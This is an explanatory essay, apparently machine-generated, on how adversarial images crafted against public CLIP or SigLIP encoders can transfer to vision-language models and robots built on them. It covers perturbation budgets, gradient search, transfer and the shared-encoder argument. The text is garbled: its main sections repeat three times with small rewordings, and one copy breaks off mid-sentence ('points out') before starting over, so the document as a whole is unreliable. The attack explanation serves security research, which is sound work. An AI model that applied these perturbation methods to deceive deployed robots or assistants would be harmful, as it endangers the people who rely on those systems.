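# Shared CLIP encoders as a supply-chain risk: adversarial images against robots and vision-language models

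## CLIP, the systems built on it, and how an altered image deceives them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. Each network is called an encoder, and each list is called an embedding, which can be treated as a point or a direction in space. OpenAI also published CLIP's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the networks behave. Developers have since built the image encoder into chat models that read pictures and robots that look for landmarks or household objects. These systems are described as "downstream" of the encoder.

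Reusing a public encoder saves developers from having to train their own, but it also lets an attacker freely copy a component of systems they cannot otherwise inspect. The attacker can alter an image until the public encoder misreads it, then show the image to a robot or chat model built on that encoder. Success depends heavily on how similar the victim's encoder is to the public one. The victim may run identical weights, a copy that its developers trained further (a fine-tuned copy), or a different encoder trained in a similar way. People tend to use the term "CLIP-based systems" for all three cases without distinguishing them, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

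### How CLIP learns to match pictures with words

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict each image's caption, but it learned slowly because people write very different things beside similar pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text. For training a model to recognise objects, matching was about four times as efficient as predicting which words a caption contains.

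Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which allows about 1.07 billion possible pairings, all but 32,768 of them wrong. CLIP scores a pairing by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If s_jk is the similarity between image j and text k, the loss for image j is

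−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ]

This loss is small only when image j is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. CLIP averages it with the corresponding loss for matching each text to its image. The temperature τ, which is also learned during training, controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. Radford and colleagues capped the factor by which it scales similarities at 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes odds of about 150 to 1, so small differences in angle can decide a match.

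The trained pair can classify images without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate label, and CLIP picks the text whose embedding is most similar to that of the image. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and a photograph of a stop sign had the embedding (4, 3). The text "a photo of a stop sign" has the embedding (3, 4), "a photo of a fire hydrant" has (5, 0) and "a photo of a picnic table" has (−3, 4). All four embeddings have length 5, so the similarities are 24/25, 20/25 and 0/25, or 0.96, 0.80 and 0, and CLIP picks "stop sign". The real model used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

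Radford and colleagues varied their training images only by random cropping. Nothing in the loss requires the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to two images whose differences are too small to see.

### Who reuses which encoder

The simplest kind of reuse leaves the encoder frozen, meaning that developers build on it without changing its weights. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Both are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, and both use OpenAI's original CLIP image encoder in the ViT-L/14 size. Connecting layers translate the encoder's output into a form that a language model can use. The language model is Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5 and MPT in OpenFlamingo.

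Robot developers adopted CLIP for similar reasons. The navigation system LM-Nav uses it to match landmarks named in an instruction with photographs on a map, and *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) lists EmbCLIP, TidyBot and CLIPort as other robot systems built around it. Most newer robot models use other encoders. OpenVLA, for example, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It joins the features of two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, passes them through a connecting layer to a language model, and decodes the result into a movement command (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *When Robots Obey the Patch*).

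Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from image-text pairs, but it learns to classify each pair separately as matching or not, instead of picking the matching text from all those in a batch. DINOv2 learns from images alone, by predicting masked parts of them, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) gives the usual reason for combining SigLIP and DINOv2, which is that DINOv2 is good at fine spatial detail and SigLIP at the concepts that instructions refer to.

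Download counts give a rough idea of how widely the public files circulate. In late July 2026, OpenAI's *Model Card* for the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP showed 23,734,261 downloads for the preceding month. A month later, OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 showed 6,420,782, although Hugging Face, which hosts both files, had listed 28.8 million for that version at the end of April. The SigLIP counts are lower. Google's *siglip-so400m-patch14-384* page showed 2,143,002 in late April, and its *SigLIP 2 So400m* page showed 801,876 for the successor model in late August. These figures count requests rather than users. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every request for a certain file in the model's folder counts as a download, so one busy server can add many. Google suggests using SigLIP 2 as a vision encoder for VLMs, whereas OpenAI's cards list any deployed use of CLIP as "currently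 out of scope".

Encoders trained on image-text matching were still the most popular choice for VLMs in late 2025, according to *Scope* (2025), but CLIP, released in 2021, now has many rivals. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 encoders to each of three small language models to test ways of predicting which encoder will work best with a language model. Several recent open models start from SigLIP or SigLIP 2, so an attacker who follows their developers' choices would study those encoders.

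What developers do with the encoder's weights varies more than the choice of encoder:

- Google's Gemma 3 keeps a SigLIP encoder of 400 million parameters frozen, while InternVL3 adapts its encoder by training it jointly with the language model, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small model for cybersecurity images, also keeps the public SigLIP frozen by default, partly to save memory.
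- Alibaba's Qwen Team started from the official SigLIP 2 weights, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and then trained every part of the model, encoder included, on more than two trillion tokens of text and images. The result descends from SigLIP 2 but is no longer the same encoder.
- Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), describes frozen encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters for most sizes of the model. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder at all. A single layer feeds patches of the raw image to the language model.

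A system described as using CLIP may use only its text encoder. *DINO-WAM* (2026), a robot model, takes its text encoder from CLIP but its image encoder from DINOv2, so there is no particular reason to expect an image that deceives CLIP's image encoder to deceive this model too.

### How small changes to many pixels add up

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Most experiments limit the alteration to a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4, a change people rarely notice.

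CLIP's ViT-L/14 typically takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. For the earlier photograph with the embedding (4, 3), we can suppose that raising any one of these values from 0 to 1 shifts the second number by 0.001, up for some values and down for others. A change of four steps out of 255, or 0.0157, then shifts it by about 0.000016. If all 150,528 values change by that much in whichever direction lowers the second number, the shifts add up to 2.36 and the embedding becomes (4, 0.64). The photograph's similarity to "a photo of a stop sign" falls from 0.96 to 0.72, while its similarity to "a photo of a fire hydrant" rises from 0.80 to 0.99, so CLIP now classifies it as a fire hydrant.

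Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. When each pixel value moves up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.006. The coordinated change is stronger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values, about 388 here. An encoder can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on an adversarial image whose pixels have changed by no more than theirs.

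To coordinate the changes, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value and how much a small change would help. Unlike the example, real encoders are not linear, so the attacker changes the image slightly, trims whatever exceeds the budget, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's aim in terms of embeddings. An untargeted attack makes the altered image's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's. A targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of a text the attacker has chosen. The embedding of another image can also serve as the target.

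Schlarmann and colleagues measured how much such a search can degrade LLaVA-1.5's captions. The model's score for captioning photographs from the COCO collection fell from 115.5 to 4.0 at a budget of 2/255, and to 3.1 at 4/255. The search followed the gradient through the entire model, including the language model, and had the correct captions to work against. These scores therefore represent a worst case and don't show how well attackers without that access would do.

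A white-box attack uses access to the victim's weights, and a black-box attack does not. In one black-box method, the attacker sends the victim many images and learns from its replies, which is slow and may arouse suspicion. In the other, the attacker has no contact with the victim while designing the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hopes that the image also deceives the victim. Success against a model other than the surrogate is called transfer.

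A shared encoder blurs the line between white-box and black-box attacks, because the attacker can have all the weights of the victim's image encoder but none of its language model's. Huang and colleagues count an attack as white-box if the victim encoder is among the surrogates, and call an earlier attack on CLIP "quasi-black-box". The label on an experiment is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack was, and it is more useful to know which weights the attacker and the victim had in common.

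### The argument from a shared encoder

Write a downstream system as h(E(x)). Here x is the image, E is the shared frozen encoder, and h is everything that comes after it, such as a language model or a robot's route planner. Suppose an attacker alters x into x′ so that E(x′) = E(t), where t is some quite different image. Then

h(E(x′)) = h(E(t)) for every h.

A chat model will describe x′ as it would describe t, and a robot will record it as the landmark in t. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about h. Using a larger language model or training h for longer doesn't help the defender, because whatever distinguished x′ from t is lost before h receives its input. If h learned to reject x′, it would have to reject t as well.

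This argument is only substitution, and I expect nobody to dispute its logic. The premise E(x′) = E(t) is doubtful.

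## CLIP, the systems built on it, and how an altered image deceives them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. Each network is an encoder, and the list it produces is an embedding, which can be treated as a point or a direction in space. OpenAI also published CLIP's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the networks behave. Developers have since built the image encoder into chat models that read pictures and robots that look for landmarks or household objects. These systems are "downstream" of the encoder.

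Reusing a public encoder spares developers the cost of training one, but an attacker can download the same encoder and study part of a system they otherwise cannot inspect. The attacker can alter an image until the public encoder misreads it, then show the image to a robot or chat model built on that encoder. Whether this works depends heavily on how similar the victim's encoder is to the public one. The victim may run the same weights, a fine-tuned copy (one its developers trained further), or a different encoder trained in a similar way. The term "CLIP-based systems" is often used for all three cases, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

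### How CLIP learns to match pictures with words

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption, but it learned slowly because people write very different things beside similar pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text. For producing a model that could recognise objects, matching was about four times as efficient as predicting which words a caption contains.

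Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which allows about 1.07 billion possible pairings, all but 32,768 of them wrong. CLIP scores a pairing by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If s_jk is the similarity between image j and text k, the loss for image j is

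−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ]

This is small only when image j is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The full loss averages this term with a second one that matches each text to the images. The temperature τ, which is also learned in training, controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. Radford and colleagues capped the factor by which it scales similarities at 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity gives odds of about 150 to 1, so small differences in angle can decide a match.

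The trained pair can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate label, and CLIP picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and a photograph of a stop sign had the embedding (4, 3). Let "a photo of a stop sign" have the embedding (3, 4), "a photo of a fire hydrant" (5, 0) and "a photo of a picnic table" (−3, 4). All four embeddings have length 5, so the similarities are 24/25, 20/25 and 0/25, or 0.96, 0.80 and 0. CLIP therefore labels the photograph a stop sign. The real model used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

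Radford and colleagues varied their training images only by cropping them at random. The loss does not penalize the encoder for giving very different embeddings to two images that look identical.

### Who reuses which encoder

The simplest way to reuse an encoder is to keep it frozen, which means building on it without changing its weights. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Both are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, and both use the ViT-L/14 version of OpenAI's original CLIP image encoder. Each adds layers that convert the encoder's output into a form its language model can use (Vicuna for LLaVA-1.5, MPT for OpenFlamingo). Both VLMs therefore inherit any flaw in how the encoder processes images.

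Robot builders also adopted CLIP. The navigation system LM-Nav uses it to match landmarks named in an instruction with photographs on a map. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) lists three more robot systems built around it: EmbCLIP, TidyBot and CLIPort. Some later robot models use other encoders. One is OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA joins the features of two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, passes them through a connecting layer to a language model, and decodes the result into a movement command.

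SigLIP is closely related to CLIP. It also learns from image-text pairs, but its loss classifies each pairing separately as right or wrong instead of comparing all the texts in a batch against each other. DINOv2 differs more from CLIP because it learns from images alone, by predicting masked patches, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. According to *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), SigLIP and DINOv2 are worth combining because DINOv2 is good at fine spatial detail and SigLIP is good at the concepts that instructions refer to.

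Download counts give a rough idea of how widely the public files circulate. In late July 2026, OpenAI's *Model Card* for the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP showed 23,734,261 downloads for the preceding month. A month later, OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 showed 6,420,782, although Hugging Face, which hosts both files, had listed 28.8 million for that version at the end of April. The SigLIP figures are lower, with 2,143,002 in late April for Google's *siglip-so400m-patch14-384* and 801,876 in late August for a successor, Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m*. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, every request for a certain file in the model's folder counts as a download, so one busy server can add many, and the figures don't show how many users a model has. Google suggests using SigLIP 2 as a vision encoder for VLMs, whereas OpenAI describes any deployed use of CLIP as "currently out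 of scope" in its model cards.

Encoders trained to match images with text were still the most popular choice for VLMs in late 2025, according to *Scope* (2025), but CLIP, released in 2021, now has many alternatives. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 encoders to each of three small language models to test ways of predicting which encoder will work best with a language model. Several recent open models start from SigLIP or SigLIP 2, and an attacker who follows their developers' choice would study those encoders.

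Some developers freeze the encoder's weights, while others train them further. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 keeps its 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder frozen, while InternVL3 adapts its own encoder through joint training. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small model for cybersecurity images, also keeps the public SigLIP frozen by default, partly to save memory. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and then trained the whole model, including the encoder, on roughly two trillion tokens of text and images, so its encoder is no longer the same as SigLIP 2.

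Some models have no separate image encoder for an attacker to study. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes frozen image encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters for most sizes of the model, but the 12-billion-parameter version has none. Instead, a single layer feeds patches of the raw image to the language model. A model can also use CLIP without using its image encoder. *DINO-WAM* (2026), a robot model, takes its text encoder from CLIP and its image encoder from DINOv2, so an image that deceives CLIP's image encoder is not especially likely to deceive DINO-WAM.

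### How small changes to many pixels add up

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Many experiments limit the alteration to a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values usually range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4, which is hard to see.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the size that CLIP's ViT-L/14 usually takes, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose that, in the earlier photograph with the embedding (4, 3), moving any one of these values across its whole range shifts the embedding's second number by 0.001, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Changing one value by four steps out of 255, or 1.57% of its range, then shifts the second number by about 0.000016. If all 150,528 values change by four steps in whichever direction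 lowers the second number, the shifts add up to 2.36, and the embedding becomes (4, 0.64). Its similarity to "a photo of a stop sign" falls from 0.96 to 0.72, while its similarity to "a photo of a fire hydrant" rises from 0.80 to 0.99, so CLIP now classifies the image as a fire hydrant.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the pixel values move up or down by chance and most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is about 0.006. The coordinated change is stronger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 388 here. An encoder can therefore handle grainy photographs and still fail on an adversarial image whose pixels have changed no more than theirs.

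To coordinate the changes, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows in which direction a small change to each pixel value helps, and by how much. Real encoders are not linear like the one in the example, so the attacker repeatedly takes a small step, trims whatever exceeds the budget and recalculates the gradient. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's aim in terms of embeddings. An untargeted attack makes the altered image's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's. A targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of a text, or of another image, that the attacker has chosen.

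Schlarmann and colleagues measured how much such a search can degrade LLaVA-1.5's performance. The model's score for captioning COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0 at a budget of 2/255, and to 3.1 at 4/255. The search used gradients through the entire model, including the language model, and had access to the correct captions. The result therefore describes a worst case and does not show what an attacker without that access could do.

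An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the victim model's weights, and black-box otherwise. In one black-box method, the attacker sends the victim many images and learns from its replies, which takes a lot of resources and may arouse suspicion. In the other, the attacker doesn't contact the victim but designs the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hopes the image will transfer, or deceive a model other than the surrogate.

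An attack on a model with a shared encoder can fall between white-box and black-box, because the attacker can have all of the encoder's weights and none of the language model's. Huang and colleagues count an attack as white-box if the victim encoder is among the surrogates, and they call an earlier attack on CLIP "quasi-black-box". These labels are a poor guide to how hard an attack was, so it is more useful to know which weights the attacker and the victim had in common.

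### The argument from a shared encoder

Write a downstream system as h(E(x)). Here x is the image, E is the shared frozen encoder, and h is everything that comes after it, such as a language model or a robot's route planner. Suppose an attacker alters x into x′ so that E(x′) = E(t), where t is some quite different image. Then

h(E(x′)) = h(E(t)) for every h.

A chat model will describe x′ as it would describe t, and a robot will match it to the landmark in t. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about h. The encoder removes whatever distinguished x′ from t before h receives its input, so using a larger language model or training h for longer doesn't help the defender, and a version of h that learned to reject x′ would also reject t.

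The argument is valid by substitution, but its premise that E(x′) equals E(t) is doubtful. CLIP's summary embedding reduces 150,528 pixel values to several hundred numbers, so many different images must share an embedding, though not necessarily images within a small budget of x. Many VLMs read much more than the summary. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* takes SigLIP's whole grid of 729 patches with 1,152 numbers each, or 839,808 numbers, from an image with only 442,368 pixel values, so these counts don't imply that any two images share the same features. Qwen3-VL also reads features from three levels inside its encoder. The argument holds only if E includes everything that h reads, so matching t in the summary embedding alone is not enough for these models.

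In practice a search brings E(x′) close to E(t) without reaching it. For systems that compare cosine similarities, close is good enough, and one can say how close. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for the embeddings that two versions of an encoder give to one image, and the same reasoning covers any two embeddings a and b compared with a text embedding c:

|cos(a, c) − cos(b, c)| ≤ 2 |a − b| / max(|a|, |b|)

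If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, no similarity score can differ by more than 0.1. Whenever the best label for t leads the others by more than 0.2, x′ gets that label too. No such simple bound applies to a language model's answer, because a small difference between embeddings might change one word and, with it, the rest of the answer. But two ordinary photographs of the same church also have different embeddings, and a good VLM calls both of them a church. The attacker probably needs to get x′ only about as close to t as those photographs are to each other, unless the remaining difference lies in a direction that ordinary photographs never produce. Differences in resizing or cropping add to the gap, as do compressed releases such as the 8-bit version of Gemma 4's smaller image encoder.

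Fine-tuning is a more serious obstacle. It replaces E with a new encoder, and two images that match under the old encoder are not guaranteed to match under the new one. They may stay close together after a little extra training, but may well not after training on the two trillion tokens used for Qwen3-VL. Lu and colleagues observe that earlier attacks on robot models, which placed visible adversarial patches in the camera's view, lost much of their effect on fine-tuned versions and on unfamiliar models.

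With a wholly different encoder the argument no longer applies, and transfer depends on how far the two encoders happen to agree. They often agree in part. When Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the visual features of one robot model to those of another, it accounted for about 65% of the variation. They also prove that, if such a map holds well enough, a large shift in the surrogate's features forces some shift in the victim's. That result concerns the size of the shift and does not guarantee that the victim's features land near those of t, so it lends more support to confusing an unknown encoder than to steering it. Common ancestry may help the attacker as well. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out

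## CLIP, the systems built on it, and how an altered image deceives them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. Each network is an encoder, and the list it produces is an embedding, which can represent a point or a direction in space. OpenAI also published CLIP's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the networks behave. Developers have since built the image encoder into chat models that read pictures and robots that look for landmarks or household objects. These systems are "downstream" of the encoder.

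Developers who reuse a public encoder avoid the cost of training their own, but attackers can download that encoder too, even when they cannot inspect the rest of the system. An attacker can alter an image until the public encoder misreads it, then show the image to a robot or chat model built on that encoder. Whether this works depends a great deal on how similar the target's encoder is to the public one. The target may use the same weights, a fine-tuned copy (one that its developers trained further), or a different encoder trained in a similar way. The term "CLIP-based systems" tends to cover all three cases, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

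### How CLIP learns to match pictures with words

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption, but it learned slowly because people write very different things beside similar pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching each text in a batch to its image. For producing a model that could recognise objects, matching was about four times as efficient as predicting which words a caption contains.

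Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which allows about 1.07 billion possible pairings, all but 32,768 of them wrong. CLIP scores a pairing by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If s_jk is the similarity between image j and text k, the loss for image j is

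−log [ exp(s_jj / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_jk / τ) ]

This is small only when image j is much more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The full loss averages it with a second term that compares each text with all the images in the batch. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. Radford and colleagues let it scale similarities by a factor of at most 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes odds of about 150 to 1, so small differences in angle can decide a match.

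The trained pair can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each candidate label, and CLIP picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, and a photograph of a stop sign had the embedding (4, 3). Let "a photo of a stop sign" have the embedding (3, 4), "a photo of a fire hydrant" (5, 0) and "a photo of a picnic table" (−3, 4). All four embeddings have length 5, so the similarities are 24/25, 20/25 and 0/25, or 0.96, 0.80 and 0, and CLIP picks the stop sign label. The real model used this method to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

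The OpenAI team varied its training images only by cropping them at random. The loss does not push the encoder to give nearly the same embedding to two images whose differences are too small to see.

### Who reuses which encoder

The simplest kind of reuse leaves the encoder frozen, so developers build on it without changing its weights. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes two well-known cases, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Both are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, and both use the ViT-L/14 size of OpenAI's original CLIP image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 connects the encoder to the language model Vicuna, and OpenFlamingo connects it to MPT, through layers that convert the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Because both systems use the same encoder, any flaw in how it processes images is present in both.

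Robot builders also use CLIP. The navigation system LM-Nav uses it to match landmarks named in an instruction with photographs on a map, and *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) lists EmbCLIP, TidyBot and CLIPort as other robot systems built around it. Some later robot models use other encoders. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA joins the features of two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, passes them through a connecting layer to a language model, and decodes the result into a movement command.

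SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, also learns from image-text pairs, but its loss classifies each pairing separately as right or wrong instead of scoring each text relative to the others in the batch. DINOv2 differs more from CLIP because it learns from images alone, by predicting masked patches, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. One reason to combine SigLIP and DINOv2, according to *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025), is that DINOv2 is good at fine spatial detail and SigLIP at the concepts that instructions refer to.

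Download counts give a rough idea of how widely the public files circulate, but they don't measure the number of users. According to the *Hub documentation* of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the files, every request for a certain file in a model's folder counts as a download, so one busy server can add many. In late July 2026, OpenAI's *Model Card* for the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP showed 23,734,261 downloads for the preceding month. OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14 showed 6,420,782 in late August, although Hugging Face had listed 28.8 million for it at the end of April. The SigLIP counts were lower, at 2,143,002 in late April for Google's *siglip-so400m-patch14-384* and 801,876 in late August for a successor, Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m*. Google suggests using SigLIP 2 as a vision encoder for VLMs, while OpenAI declares any deployed use of CLIP "currently out of scope".

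Encoders trained to match images with text were still the most popular choice for VLMs in late 2025, according to *Scope* (2025), but CLIP, released in 2021, now has many rivals. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 encoders to each of three small language models to test ways of predicting which encoder will work best with a language model. Several recent open models start from SigLIP or SigLIP 2, so an attacker targeting those models would study those encoders.

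Some developers keep the encoder's weights frozen, and others train them further. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 keeps its 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder frozen, while InternVL3 adapts its encoder through joint training. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small model for cybersecurity images, also keeps the public SigLIP frozen by default, partly to save memory. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and then trained every part of the model, including the encoder, on roughly two trillion tokens of text and images, so its encoder is no longer the same as the public one.

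Some models have no separate image encoder for an attacker to study. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, 2026) describes frozen image encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters for most sizes of the model, but in the 12-billion-parameter version a single layer feeds patches of the raw image to the language model. Other models use CLIP but not its image encoder. *DINO-WAM* (2026), a robot model, takes its text encoder from CLIP and its image encoder from DINOv2, so an image that deceives CLIP's image encoder is not especially likely to deceive DINO-WAM.

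### How small changes to many pixels add up

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. Many experiments limit the alteration to a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4, which is hard to see.

CLIP's ViT-L/14 usually takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 150,528 values. Suppose that in the earlier photograph, whose embedding is (4, 3), moving any one of these values across its whole range shifts the embedding's second number by 0.001, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Four steps out of 255 is 1.57% of the range, so moving one value that far shifts the second number by about 0.000016. If all 150,528 values move four steps in whichever direction lowers the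 second number, the shifts add up to 2.36, and the embedding becomes (4, 0.64). Its similarity to "a photo of a stop sign" falls from 0.96 to 0.72, while its similarity to "a photo of a fire hydrant" rises from 0.80 to 0.99, so CLIP now classifies the photograph as a fire hydrant.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. When each pixel value moves up or down by chance, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about 0.006. The coordinated change has an effect about 388 times larger, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixel values. An encoder can therefore work well on grainy photographs but fail on an adversarial image whose pixel changes are no larger than the grain.

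The attacker coordinates the changes using the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change helps the attack and how much it helps. Real encoders do not respond in the straight-line way of the example, so the attacker takes a small step, trims whatever exceeds the budget, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's aim in terms of embeddings. An untargeted attack makes the altered image's embedding as dissimilar as possible from the original's. A targeted attack moves it towards the embedding of a text the attacker has chosen, though the embedding of another image works just as well as a target.

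Schlarmann and colleagues tested such a search against LLaVA-1.5. The model's score for captioning COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0 at a budget of 2/255, and to 3.1 at 4/255. The researchers computed gradients through the entire model, including the language model, and used the correct captions to guide the search. The result is therefore a worst case and doesn't measure what an attacker without that access could do.

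An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the victim model's weights and black-box otherwise. One black-box method is to send the victim many images and learn from its replies, which takes a lot of resources and may arouse suspicion. The other is to design the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, without querying the victim. The attacker then hopes for transfer, meaning that the image also deceives a model other than the surrogate.

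When a victim system uses a shared encoder, an attacker can have all of the encoder's weights and none of the language model's, so the attack is neither fully white-box nor fully black-box. Huang and colleagues count an attack as white-box if the victim's encoder is among the surrogates, and they call the setting of an earlier attack on CLIP "quasi-black-box". The label on an experiment is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack was, and it is more useful to know which weights the attacker and the victim had in common.

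### The argument from a shared encoder

Write a downstream system as h(E(x)). Here x is the image, E is the shared frozen encoder, and h is everything that comes after it, such as a language model or a robot's route planner. Suppose an attacker alters x into x′ so that E(x′) = E(t), where t is some quite different image. Then

h(E(x′)) = h(E(t)) for every h.

A chat model will describe x′ as it would describe t, and a robot will file it under the landmark in t. The attacker does not need to know anything about h. Using a larger language model or training h for longer does not help the defender, because the encoder has already discarded whatever distinguished x′ from t. If h were trained to reject x′, it would have to reject t as well.

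The argument only substitutes equal values, so its logic is hard to dispute, but its premise that E(x′) equals E(t) is doubtful. CLIP's summary embedding reduces 150,528 pixel values to several hundred numbers, so many different images must share an embedding, though not necessarily images within a small perturbation budget of x. Some VLMs use much more than the summary. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* takes SigLIP's whole grid of 729 patches with 1,152 numbers each. That is 839,808 numbers from an image with only 442,368 pixel values, so the counts alone don't force any two images to share the same features. Qwen3-VL also uses features from three levels inside its encoder. The argument holds only if E includes everything that h takes as input, so matching t in the summary embedding is not enough when h uses more than that.

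In practice a search brings E(x′) close to E(t) without reaching it. For systems that compare cosine similarities, close can be good enough, and one can say how close. Schlarmann and colleagues prove an inequality for the embeddings that two versions of an encoder give to one image, and the same reasoning covers any two embeddings a and b compared with a text embedding c:

|cos(a, c) − cos(b, c)| ≤ 2 |a − b| / max(|a|, |b|)

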